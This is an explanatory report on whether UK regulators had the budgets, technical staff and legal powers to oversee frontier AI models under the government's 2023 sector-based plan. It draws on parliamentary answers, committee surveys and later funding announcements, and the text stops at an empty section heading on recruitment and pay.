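# UK regulators' capacity to oversee frontier AI in 2023

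## The UK's plan for AI oversight in 2023

In March 2023 the United Kingdom government proposed having the country's existing regulators oversee artificial intelligence (AI), each within its own field, instead of creating a new AI regulator. The proposal came four months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It had to cover both the narrow systems that banks and hospitals had used for years and the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. During 2023 the government came to use the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Whether the plan could work for frontier AI depended heavily on the regulators' money, staff, technical knowledge and legal powers.

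### Regulators and their duties

*Principles of effective regulation* (2021), a guide by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, defines regulation as a set of rules and expected behaviours that one or more regulators enforce. Regulation mostly applies to people and firms that government does not direct itself. A regulator gets its powers from primary legislation (Acts of Parliament) and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under those Acts), so it cannot take on a new field merely because that field has become important. When ministers wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to police online safety, they had to prepare a bill, which they published in draft in May 2021.

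Most regulators are also somewhat independent of ministers. The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2020-21* (2022) describes several legal forms that regulators take. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for example, answers to Parliament through its parent department, while most regulators account directly for their spending. Ministers usually help appoint a regulator's board and sometimes issue guidance on their priorities.

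The same auditors counted around 90 regulatory bodies, excluding local authorities. The largest, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, spent £585 million in 2020-21, while the smallest spend around £100,000 a year. The count is approximate. The official *List of UK regulators* (2026) includes bodies that "can be considered" to have statutory regulatory functions, and officials revise it from time to time (they removed the Office for Environmental Protection in March 2026). Any of these bodies could have had a role in overseeing AI in 2023, because AI has uses in every sector and the government's plan covered the whole economy.

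Many of the regulators already had full workloads. One witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that some had gained so many responsibilities over the years that they could hardly deliver on all of them at once, partly because they lacked resources. In the years just before the AI plan, according to the National Audit Office, Ofcom gained new work on online safety, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on state subsidies and digital markets, and the Health and Safety Executive on building safety.

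### The white paper of 29 March 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in 2023, less than two months after ministers created the department. UK ministers use white papers to publish policy proposals, often ahead of a bill. This one drew on a view the government had held since 2018, that the UK should regulate AI at the point of use and through existing regulators (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

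DSIT defended this choice by arguing that risk depends on context. A system that detects superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger even in critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. DSIT therefore argued that the people who know the context should regulate AI. It thought a new cross-sector AI regulator would add confusion and probably conflict with existing regulators.

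To keep the regulators consistent with one another, DSIT gave them five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should function reliably and securely, and those responsible should assess and manage the risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
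- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of how organisations supply and use AI, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

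Each regulator was to work out how the principles applied to AI within its remit, write guidance on how to comply, and coordinate with other regulators where a business answered to more than one. Even a single product could require work from several regulators. In one of DSIT's examples, a fictional recruitment company uses software to shortlist job applicants. Guidance for that software would involve the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate.

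The principles had no legal force of their own. DSIT chose not to put them in statute at first, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. It expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary approach worked well enough. Even under that duty, a regulator would only have had to show that it had taken account of the principles, and could still have decided that its sector needed no action.

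Some regulators had already told DSIT that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles, and the department did not plan to extend any regulator's remit. A regulator with a tight budget therefore had to weigh voluntary work on AI against work the law required.

DSIT acknowledged that regulators had uneven starting points. Its research had found potential gaps at many regulators, though not all. Some lacked technical expertise in AI, knowledge of how one AI use can fall under several sets of rules, or intelligence about how firms were using the technology. Others had trouble adapting as organisations, such as in spreading new knowledge internally or working with the bodies that write technical standards. The department warned that enforcement might be inconsistent and that confident regulators might stretch their remits to fill perceived gaps. It offered options for consultation,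 including a shared pool of AI experts, and promised "central functions", government teams that would assess risks across sectors and support the regulators.

These problems were known before 2023. As Ritchie and colleagues note, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had pointed to missing expertise, poor coordination and scarce resources in 2022. In the autumn of 2023, *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for Government, pointed out that the plan relied on each regulator keeping up its own expertise as models became more capable. The explainer described it as unclear whether the promised central support would amount to a unit with enough skill and authority to help regulators do so.

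### Why foundation models strain a plan built around uses

The white paper called the new general-purpose systems "foundation models". Developers train these models on vast quantities of data, and the models can then perform a wide range of tasks. Large language models, which work with text, are the best-known kind. A House of Lords Library (2023) briefing for peers adds that a foundation model can do tasks for which nobody explicitly trained it, the feature that matters most for regulation, and that further training, known as fine-tuning, can adapt it to a particular purpose. Frontier AI, in the 2023 sense, refers to the most capable foundation models, which are a minority of the category.

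A developer builds and trains an AI model, while a deployer uses it in a product or service. One company can do both, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but a deployer often buys access to a model it had no part in making. The term "AI supplier" in DSIT's glossary covered both roles, since it included anyone with a part in research, training, deployment or sale.

Suppose a bank, a maker of medical software and an online shop all build assistants on the same language model. The FCA can question the bank about its assistant, the MHRA can examine the medical product if it counts as a medical device, and the CMA can look into how the shop treats its customers. But the developer chose the training data, and decided how to test the model and when to release it, before any of these companies was involved. If the model has a flaw, all three products may inherit it, and each regulator may find the resulting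 problem in one product without being in a position to deal with the flaw in the model.

DSIT wrote that defects in a foundation model could quickly affect every product adapted from it, and that large language models were unlikely to be directly "caught" within the remit of any single regulator. Some laws do apply to training. Data protection law, for example, covers personal data that a developer uses to design or train a model, but it does not address every problem that can arise in training. DSIT nevertheless judged it premature to take specific regulatory action on foundation models. It promised to make large language models a core focus of its monitoring, and raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for models above a certain size, which officials could measure by the amount of computing power used in training.

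DSIT was cautious because of concerns about who should carry responsibility. Developers cannot foresee every context in which others will use their models, and DSIT thought that placing too much responsibility on them would hamper innovation. Placing it on businesses that use AI without developing it could discourage them from adopting it. This argument has some merit where the harm comes from a deployer's own choices, such as using a general chatbot to give medical advice. It is much weaker for flaws that arise in training, which a deployer may be unable to detect or repair.

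It is weaker still for harms that belong to no sector. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the phrase "frontier AI regulation" spread in 2023 as a name for rules on the most powerful models, those with capabilities that might help in cyber or biological attacks and threaten public safety. Such a model could do harm even if no bank, hospital or shop deployed it. The white paper left these risks to the planned central teams, which were to monitor improbable but severe dangers, including AI-related biosecurity risks.

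DSIT acknowledged that few organisations develop foundation models and many more deploy them. A body that oversaw developers would need to know a handful of companies very well. The UK's plan regulates uses of AI instead, so dozens of regulators need some understanding of the same few models, and most have no dealings with the companies that make them.

### Three parts of capacity

Capacity here means money and staff, technical expertise, and legal powers. This division follows the advice of the National Audit Office, whose auditors look for funding adequate to a regulator's objectives, suitable skills and staffing, and powers that match its responsibilities and resources. It also resembles DSIT's list of what might stop regulators from applying the principles: the scope of their remits and insufficient powers or capabilities.

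The auditors' case studies show that these parts can fail separately. The Food Standards Agency's crime unit received resources in 2018 to tackle food fraud, but it lacked the full range of investigative powers and had to work with police forces. Parliament extended the Gambling Commission's powers in 2014, but by 2020 the commission had identified gaps in its skills, including in cryptocurrency and addictive technologies. It could not raise licence fees to pay for filling these gaps because it had no authority to change the fees.

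A regulator overseeing frontier AI would need to fund staff whose main job is to follow the technology, because developers release new models often and an inquiry into one may reveal little about its successor. Such staff are expensive. The National Audit Office advises policymakers to review a regulator's funding when its work requires skills that are rare or in demand, and in 2023 AI skills were both.

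A capable generalist can check whether a developer has written a risk assessment, but a technical audit, which examines a system's data, behaviour or inner workings directly, requires much deeper expertise. Staff must design tests, run them on the model, and judge whether a reassuring result means that the model is safe or only that the test was poor. A regulator in 2023 could not simply have hired people who knew the answers because, according to DSIT, researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or how much they can do.

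Regulators would need legal powers over developers as well as deployers. At a minimum, they would need to be able to demand information about training and testing. To act before harm occurs, they would also need access to models before release and the power to require changes or stop the release, with penalties for refusal. Several of the leading developers were American, so the law's territorial reach also matters, and DSIT did not propose to change it. Gambling law offers a precedent for extending that reach. Until the 2014 legislation, the Gambling Commission had only limited powers over websites based outside Great Britain. The new law brought all commercial gambling provided in Great Britain under the Commission's licensing, wherever the operator was based.

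A shortage in one part of a regulator's capacity tends to make the other parts less useful. The power to compel a company to hand over test results is of little use if nobody on the regulator's staff can interpret them, and skilled staff without a right of access see only what the company is willing to show.

### From the white paper to the consultation response

DSIT published the white paper for consultation and replied in February 2024. The main public events in between, as dated by Ritchie and colleagues, the Institute for Government and the House of Lords Library, were these:

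- 29 March 2023: DSIT publishes the white paper.
- 30 May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 7 June 2023: The government announces that the UK will host the first global summit on AI safety.
- 24 July 2023: The House of Lords debates advanced AI and how to regulate it.
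- 18 September 2023: The CMA publishes its initial report on foundation models.
- 19 September 2023: The government announces a pilot advice service for AI innovators, run by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom work together.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and the government's Frontier AI Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
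- February 2024: DSIT responds to the consultation, keeping the sector-based approach for the time being but accepting that binding rules for highly capable general-purpose systems may become necessary.

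## Budgets and staff time for AI at the regulators

A regulator that wanted more people working on AI in 2023 had to pay for them out of fees or a government grant, or move staff from other work. Its options depended mostly on funding arrangements that predated ChatGPT.

### Fees, grants and spending caps

The FCA gets all its funding from fees on the firms it regulates. Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms providers and postal companies fees based on their revenues and on how much work it does in each sector. The ICO also collects fees and supplements them with grant-in-aid, which is money a government department pays towards a public body's running costs. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described these arrangements in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), at the end of an inquiry that began in October 2022.

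A regulator like the FCA can enlarge a team by charging the firms it regulates more. It must justify the increase to them, but it does not have to wait for a minister to provide the money. In June 2023 the Treasury described the financial regulators as responsible for determining their own resources. A regulator that depends on a grant must persuade its department to pay more or drop other work.

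Ofcom's income comes from industry, but the Treasury limits its total spending. Dame Melanie Dawes, its chief executive, told the committee that this limit had been flat in cash terms for many years. A flat limit covers less each year as salaries and prices rise. She said Ofcom had coped by becoming more efficient, but would need new resources if the government wanted it to do more on AI.

Another drawback of fees is that banks and insurers would pay for any specialists the FCA hired to study a frontier model. A bank that builds an assistant on a language model pays the FCA, but the model's developer pays nothing unless it also runs a regulated financial business.

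The Commons committee also cited a House of Lords inquiry and the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body on ethics in public office. The Lords inquiry found in February 2024 that some regulators seemed to lack the resources even for their existing functions. Regulators had told the standards committee that AI was a strategic priority, but that tight finances limited how quickly and widely they could respond to it.

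### The written answers of June 2023

In May 2023 an MP asked DSIT how much each existing regulator spent on AI and how many staff it had working on it. Paul Scully, the minister who replied, gave no numbers and wrote that identifying distinct "AI resource" was "not a straightforward exercise". On 8 June Lucy Powell, a Labour MP, asked departments individually how much each of their regulators had spent on regulating AI, what proportion of its budget that was, how many staff worked on it wholly or partly, and whether the regulator planned to add resources. Ministers answered in the middle of that month. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has copies of the questions and answers.

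The most specific answers came from the Department for Work and Pensions, the Government Equalities Office, the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business and Trade and the Ministry of Justice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and the Ministry of Defence said plainly that they had little or nothing to report.

| Regulator | Staff time on AI, June 2023 | Money for AI | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
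| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | None wholly; about ten contributed materially over 12 months | No specific budget | Reallocate as risks emerge |
| The Pensions Regulator | None wholly | No specific budget | Reallocate as risks emerge |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | No figure | £170,950 project grant | Continue to build capability |
| EHRC | 20–25 people for part of their time | About £160,000 in 2022–23, besides staff costs | Limited room to increase |
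| Office for Statistics Regulation | 0.33 full-time equivalent (FTE) | No figure | No increase |
| CMA | About 2,300 hours on one project | No figure | Dependent on the project's findings and other demands |
| Legal Services Board | Equivalent of three people, on technology generally | About £150,000 for staff and £50,000 for research a year | Keep under review |
| Ofgem and the North Sea Transition Authority (energy) | No figure | None spent | Not stated |
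| Defence Safety Authority | No dedicated posts | No figure | Preparatory work within existing teams |

Only the two energy regulators in the table have a figure for the share of their budget spent on AI, and both had spent nothing. The staff figures are hard to compare. The third of a post at the Office for Statistics Regulation went on guidance about all kinds of statistical models, including simple linear regressions. The Legal Services Board counted all its work on technology and innovation. At the HSE, a person who "materially contributed" might have spent a week on AI or most of the year. The EHRC's 20 to 25 people would amount to four or five full-time staff if each gave one day a week, but only about one if each gave one day a month.

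Most of the regulators with the closest interest in AI are missing from the table. Of the four members of the DRCF, only the CMA has a figure. DSIT gave no figures for the ICO, Ofcom, the Intellectual Property Office or the Phone-paid Services Authority because, it said, their AI work was part of wider activity and hard to separate out. The Treasury gave none for the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England or the Payment Systems Regulator, and asked them to write to Powell directly. The Home Office and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport also said they could not separate AI from other work, and the Department for Transport said that not all of its regulators separated the two. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities said it had no regulator of AI.

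A regulator that gave no figure may still have been working on AI. DSIT said that the ICO and Ofcom had already taken significant steps to build skills, partly through joint work in the DRCF. It is also reasonable to argue that a separate AI budget would be a poor measure under the government's plan, because the white paper proposed that regulators treat AI as part of their ordinary work. For example, an inspector who examines a factory machine is doing ordinary safety work whether or not the machine contains AI. The argument is less convincing for frontier AI, because routine inspections do not involve following the release of new general-purpose models.

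More than two months after the government published the white paper, ministers could not say in their answers what most regulators spent on AI, so they had no firm basis for estimating how much more the regulators would need. Several ministers wrote that the consultation would establish what capacity regulators required.

Departments also differed on whether their regulators were responsible for AI. The energy department described Ofgem and the North Sea Transition Authority as "not directly responsible for regulating AI", and the business department wrote much the same about the Office for Product Safety and Standards and the Financial Reporting Council. No statute had made any UK regulator the regulator of AI, so in a narrow sense this was true of all of them. But the government's plan depended on such regulators overseeing AI anyway, and a regulator that does not consider AI its responsibility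 is unlikely to budget for it.

### What the CMA's 2,300 hours amount to

Only the CMA's entry in the table concerns foundation models specifically, and it looks like a large commitment. The Department for Business and Trade reported that staff recorded about 2,300 hours on the CMA's initial review of foundation models between 27 March and 2 June 2023, which the department converted to "approximately 7 FTE".

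That period contained 45 working days, excluding five bank holidays. A full-time employee who works about 7.3 hours a day would record about 330 hours in that time, and 2,300 divided by 330 is about 7. The department's figure of 7 FTE is therefore the average size of the team over ten weeks. Over a whole year, a full-time employee works roughly 225 days after holidays, or about 1,640 hours. On that basis, 2,300 hours is about 1.4 staff-years, so reading "7 FTE" as seven permanent posts would overstate the effort fivefold.

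The count also ended well before the review was finished. According to the CMA's page *AI Foundation Models* (2023), 2 June was only the deadline for outside submissions, and the report came out on 18 September. Will Hayter (2023), a senior director at the CMA, gave a fuller figure in a letter to a Lords committee that October, writing that between 15 and 20 people had contributed to the review, equivalent to about 10 FTE over four months. That is roughly 3.3 staff-years, which probably includes many of the hours reported in June.

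Hayter also explained that the CMA normally assembles a team of lawyers, economists, technologists and policy staff for a particular project, and redeploys them when the project ends. This let the CMA start on foundation models at about the time the white paper appeared, without waiting for new money, but work on AI then had to compete with its other work. Hayter wrote that the CMA was starting a further programme of work on foundation models and building longer-term expertise, though in June the business department had said that future staffing would depend partly on "other demands at that time".

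### Project grants and flat budgets

Other regulators relied on grants for particular projects. The Office for Nuclear Regulation received its £170,950 from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government fund for regulatory experiments. The grant paid for the pilot of a regulatory sandbox for AI in the nuclear sector, run with the Environment Agency. (A sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies can try out a new technology under a regulator's eye.)

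Health bodies received far more. The Department of Health and Social Care told Powell that it had provided £11,774,263.82 to regulators and evaluators through the NHS AI Lab, a programme to bring AI into the health service. Among other things, the money paid for:

- a taskforce of four people drawn from the main health regulators
- a joint advice service on AI and digital regulation, from four bodies including the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission
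- MHRA research on using synthetic data to train and validate AI
- MHRA guidance on standard practices for developing AI-driven technologies
- changes to the MHRA's Yellow Card system, which monitors the safety of healthcare products already on the market.

The department did not give a sum for each item. Some of the money went to work that only partly concerned AI, such as the Yellow Card changes, so £11.8 million is best read as an upper limit on what these bodies received from the Lab for regulating AI. The department also did not say how many staff at each regulator worked on AI or what share of each regulator's budget went to it.

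Grants of this kind suit tasks with an end, such as running a trial or writing guidance, but they are a poor way to fund the continuous attention that frontier AI needs. When the grant runs out, the regulator has to pay the salaries from its ordinary budget or lose the people who have just learned the subject. These grants also each went to AI within a single sector. The nuclear and health regulators may have learned a good deal about AI in reactors and hospitals, but the grants did not pay anyone to monitor the general-purpose models that other companies were starting to build into their products.

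The funds reported to Powell included no comparable grant for the EHRC, although it had made AI a priority in its strategic plan for 2022 to 2025. Its settlement for 2023–24 was flat in cash terms at a time of high inflation. Maria Caulfield, the minister who answered for the Government Equalities Office, wrote that the commission would have to prioritise and would have "limited flexibility" to put more into AI during the year. The £160,000 that the commission spent in 2022–23, on top of staff time, had to cover every use of AI in the economy that might discriminate.

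### The £10 million of February 2024

The government first offered money to regulators generally alongside its response to the white paper consultation. In a press release of 6 February 2024, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, it announced £10 million to "prepare and upskill regulators". The money would help them develop research and practical tools for monitoring AI in their sectors, which might include new ways of examining AI systems technically. As described, this was close to what regulators of frontier AI would need.

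The new fund for regulators was small beside the other sums in the same press release. In the headline, the government promised over £100 million "to support regulators and advance research and innovation", but nearly £90 million of it was for nine research hubs and a partnership with the United States. The government had also put £100 million into the AI Safety Institute. The NHS AI Lab had given health bodies more than the new fund offered to regulators in all sectors.

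In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". It calculated that an equal split among the 14 regulators the government had asked to publish their AI plans would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported annual UK turnover. The comparison shows how much richer the companies are than the regulators, but it is not a good test of whether the money was enough, because a regulator does not need to match a company's revenue to supervise it.

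The cost of staff is a better guide. An equal share for each regulator would have been about £714,000. The Legal Services Board's figures from June 2023 work out at about £50,000 a year for each policy or research post, and at that rate £714,000 pays for 14 people for one year or nearly five people for three years. It would pay for fewer machine-learning specialists, because private companies also wanted to hire them. This would still have been a large increase for a regulator with a third of a post on AI. But the announcement promised no renewal, and a regulator cannot safely build a permanent technical team on a single payment. For that reason the committee's verdict seems right, though its comparison with Microsoft does little to support it.

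In the consultation response, the government described the £10 million as a way to "jumpstart" regulators' capabilities rather than as a full budget. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and Sarah Munby, the most senior official in her department, told the committee that support would continue as required. The committee wanted a firmer commitment. It recommended that the next government agree further funding with the regulators, "commensurate to the scale of the task", and consider a one-off or recurring industry levy to supplement or replace money from the Treasury.

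A levy could reach the developers of frontier models, which sector fees do not. Its effect would depend largely on who paid it, which the committee left open. A charge on developers would place the cost at the source of the models, but Parliament would probably have to legislate carefully to collect it from companies based abroad. A charge on every business that uses AI would have a broader base but would again place the cost of scrutinising a model on the developer's customers. A levy alone would not have solved Ofcom's problem, since the Treasury limits how much Ofcom spends even when industry provides the money.

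A Labour government took office after the July 2024 general election, and the committee published the government's reply as a *1st Special Report* (2025) on 10 January 2025. Tom Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the government promised funding to boost regulators' AI capabilities and said it was committed to giving them "the right expertise and resources". SCL's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), emphasised support through the Regulatory Innovation Office, which ministers set up in October 2024 to remove regulatory barriers to new technology. Neither summary mentions a levy or a new sum of money. Feryal Clark, a minister at DSIT, repeated the commitment on expertise and resources to Parliament a few days after the reply was published.

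### Funding in 2025 and 2026

It is difficult to trace how the government spent the £10 million. By autumn 2025, the money on offer came from the Regulatory Innovation Office under other names. MLex reported in *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) that the government had announced £2.7 million in early September to help regulators develop their capability. In *One Year On*, published that October, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) put the year's awards from its "new AI Capability Fund" at £3.6 million. It is unclear whether this was part of the £10 million or additional to it. The office had also just awarded about £8.9 million through the latest round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which funds innovative projects in many fields besides AI.

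The purpose of the money had changed more than its amount. In February 2024 ministers had talked about tools for monitoring AI risks and examining AI systems. The Regulatory Innovation Office described its AI Capability Fund as a way to help regulators adopt tools such as AI themselves, so that they could approve products faster and reduce the compliance burden on business. The projects that DIGIT, a technology news site, listed in 2025 largely fit that description. They included AI-assisted analysis of accident reports and pilots in nuclear waste management. The recipients included the Civil Aviation Authority, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and Ofgem, which had spent nothing on regulating AI two years before. The DRCF received £800,000 from the same fund for a digital library where businesses could look up the rules that apply to them (DRCF, 2025).

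A regulator that uses AI in its own work will learn something about how the technology fails, and companies may comply more readily with rules they can find. Both benefits are real, but providing them is not the same as paying people to examine the models that companies sell.

In September 2025 DSIT told Parliament that departments were helping regulators with their "AI capability needs", but did not name a sum. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister at DSIT, described the letters to the House of Lords that June, in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). On funding, she cited the Pioneer Fund and the AI Capability Fund, and gave the example of a tool the MHRA was developing to analyse how drugs interact in patients with heart disease. She also told peers that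 the government would give the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) the funding it needed through the spending review, but made no such promise to the regulators.

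## Technical expertise inside the regulators

A regulator with money for AI work still needs people who know how to examine a model. Examining a model involves getting access to it, designing tests, running them and interpreting the results. Each step requires different skills, and one person rarely has them all.

### What it takes to examine a foundation model

A tester with ordinary access uses a model as a customer would, sending it text and reading what comes back. This is enough to find many faults, but the answers are affected by filters and hidden instructions that the developer can change without notice. Deeper access could mean a version without filters, records of the training data, or the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. To arrange this access, a regulator needs lawyers who know what they can ask for, engineers who can work with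 the developer's systems, and security staff who can keep the weights from leaking. Some developers publish their weights, which makes access easy but does not simplify the remaining steps.

The tester must then turn a legal concern into something measurable. Suppose the EHRC wanted to know whether a language model that sorts job applications treats people differently by ethnic background. Its staff could write 100 CVs, put each under 20 names that people associate with different ethnic groups, and ask the model to score all 2,000. A discrimination lawyer would need to say what difference in scores matters in law. A statistician would work out how many CVs and names the test requires, and someone familiar with language models would check that slightly rewording the request does not reverse the result.

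Testing a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, requires people who understand how attackers work and people practised at getting past a model's safeguards. Without them, the model may fail at a task it would complete for a more skilled user. Regulators had few established tests to borrow in 2023. The government's chief scientific adviser said AI did not yet have tests comparable even to the first stage of a medical trial, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

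Running the tests takes computing power. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the tester has to repeat it. With ten repeats, the CV test grows to 20,000 requests. A regulator can afford this for short texts if it pays to use the developer's service. Testing how a model carries out long tasks costs far more, as does running a large model on the regulator's own machines, which requires specialised chips and engineers to maintain them.

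Experience with older kinds of AI helps least with interpreting how a model reaches its outputs. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, had built AI models at a financial technology company. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 25 October, she argued that data scientists have techniques for looking inside a "black box". Her example was credit risk, where the builder controls what goes into the model and can find which variables most affected the result. A simple credit model might use a few dozen variables, such as income and missed payments, whereas a language model accepts any text, and even its developer cannot always trace how an input led to an output. Someone who has checked credit models will know the statistics but will have much to learn before they can explain what a language model does.

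Even when a safety test gives a clear result, someone still has to decide what result is acceptable. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the audit firm Holistic AI, told the Lords committee that it would be challenging to agree on the pass or fail rate for safety tests.

Dame Melanie Dawes of Ofcom described a simpler procedure to MPs at the October hearing. Ofcom would start from harm to users and work backwards, asking what an algorithm is for, what data it uses and what effects it has. This procedure suits the algorithm that chooses posts for a teenager's social media feed, because one company runs it for a known purpose. It suits a foundation model less well, because the model has no single purpose and its effects appear in the products of many companies, some of them outside Ofcom's remit.

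### The Alan Turing Institute's study of 2022

The government commissioned research on regulators' readiness for AI before ChatGPT existed. The Alan Turing Institute published the results in 2022 as *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. The institute's researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors, and a working group of regulators convened by the ICO commented throughout. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers also set out to build a survey tool for tracking readiness.

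The researchers separated the regulation of AI, which means overseeing its use by others, from "AI for regulation", in which a regulator uses AI for its own work. They found significant gaps in both. The gaps existed across the regulatory system as a whole, within individual organisations, and among the people taking part. Many regulators were at an early stage, and all of them faced similar obstacles:

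- limited knowledge and skills
- too little coordination with other regulators
- difficulty in leading and managing change
- shortage of resources.

Interviewees also said it was hard to attract and keep talented staff. They wanted a shared vocabulary for AI because regulators did not all use the same terms.

Because the study relied on interviews, it mostly recorded what regulators thought they lacked. It also covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence about foundation models. But a regulator that struggled with the older, narrower systems of 2022 was unlikely to find general-purpose models easier to oversee a year later.

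The Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub to help regulators with the obstacles they shared. The hub would train staff, build tools, look for gaps in regulation and let regulators share technical experts. Joining would be voluntary. It would be hosted by a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with links to researchers across the country, a description that fits the institute.

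The institute may have had an interest in the outcome, but foundation models strengthened the case for its proposal. If banks, hospitals and shops all build on the same model, one skilled team can examine it for all their regulators, rather than dozens of teams competing for the same few specialists. However, only the EHRC can say what would count as discrimination in the CV test, and each regulator would still need someone who could ask the hub a useful question and understand the answer.

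The white paper's option of a shared pool of AI experts would have met a similar need. The DRCF's pilot advice service, the "AI and Digital Hub", was instead for businesses whose products fell under more than one regulator. The government promised £2 million for it in September 2023.

### The Lords survey of ten regulators

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the fullest count of regulators' technical staff in 2023, as part of its inquiry into large language models. It wrote to ten regulators on 14 September and received their replies in October, according to the UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), a list of the inquiry's publications. The committee asked, among other things, how prepared the regulators were to carry out the white paper's plan.

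The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published staffing figures for the regulators in February 2024, giving them in full-time equivalents under the heading "indicative". The table below separates AI governance staff from data scientists and other technical staff.

| Regulator | AI governance staff | Data science and other technical staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0 dedicated; related work draws on more than 20 | 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts | Recruiting |
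| ICO | 9; "a much larger number" on AI-related issues | No figure | Under review |
| EHRC | 0 | 0 data scientists | Wants data scientists but has limited funding |
| CMA | 0; numerous staff involved in AI projects | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
| MHRA | 1.5 | 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
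| Ofqual (exams and qualifications) | 0 | A range of data experts, no figure | Under review |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | 1.5, with a large working group | 82 data scientists, plus other machine-learning experts | None |
| FCA | No separate figure; 3 in an AI lab, 9 on sandboxes, 5 on emerging technology | More than 75 data scientists | None |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists | Under review |
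| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists in 2024 |

Technical staff were concentrated in a few regulators. Ofcom, the FCA and the Bank of England with the PRA had at least 217 data scientists and machine-learning experts between them, while the other regulators that gave a number had 19 data scientists in total. Regulators with many data scientists did not necessarily have staff assigned to AI governance. Six of the ten regulators reported no AI governance specialists, and the ICO, the MHRA and the Bank with the PRA reported a total of 12, including nine at the ICO.

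Data scientists at a regulator often do work unrelated to examining other organisations' AI. Most of the 82 at the Bank and the PRA worked either in the PRA or in monetary policy, which concerns interest rates and inflation. In responses published by the UK government, the advertising regulator says it uses its own AI system to collect online advertisements and pick out likely problems for its experts to review. The Turing Institute's term for this kind of use is "AI for regulation". The staff who build such a system could help to test a company's model, but only by stopping their other work or dividing their time.

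A regulator could do serious work on AI without having AI governance specialists. The Competition and Markets Authority reported having none in October 2023, a few weeks after it had published a long review of foundation models, but many of its staff were involved in AI projects.

The EHRC's two counts probably differ for a similar reason. In the June 2023 written answers, a minister reported that 20 to 25 of its staff spent part of their time on AI. That autumn, the Lords committee recorded no AI governance specialists or data scientists there. The counts can both be correct if the 20 to 25 were lawyers and policy staff who also covered other subjects. Read alone, the first figure overstates the commission's ability to examine a model, while the second leaves out the AI work it was already doing.

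Other figures vary with the wording of the question. Dawes told MPs in October that about 50 of Ofcom's roughly 1,350 staff worked in data science and machine learning. The Lords committee's figure for the same autumn was 60. Dawes also said Ofcom had begun building a team of about 15 people "on large language models" some five years earlier. Such models were still a research topic in 2018, so the team probably began with language technology more broadly. Rusu said the FCA's 75 specialists worked in "advanced analytics", within a data and technology division of about 500 people. The Lords committee listed more than 75 FCA data scientists.

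Each regulator chose what to count, and the published table does not define AI governance. The differences between 82 data scientists and two, or between nine governance staff and none, are probably too large for definitions alone to explain, but smaller differences mean little. The table also leaves out the great majority of the UK's 90 or so regulators, many of which were probably less prepared. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 17 October, Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, described some regulators as world-leading but thought others had not even considered what AI meant for their remits.

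Holden also argued that not every regulator needs the same depth of knowledge. This is reasonable, since a regulator would waste money on a testing team if the firms it oversees hardly use language models. But every regulator needs to know enough to recognise when AI has caused a problem, and a small one may be unable to do so until it hires somebody who understands AI.

### Recruitment and pay

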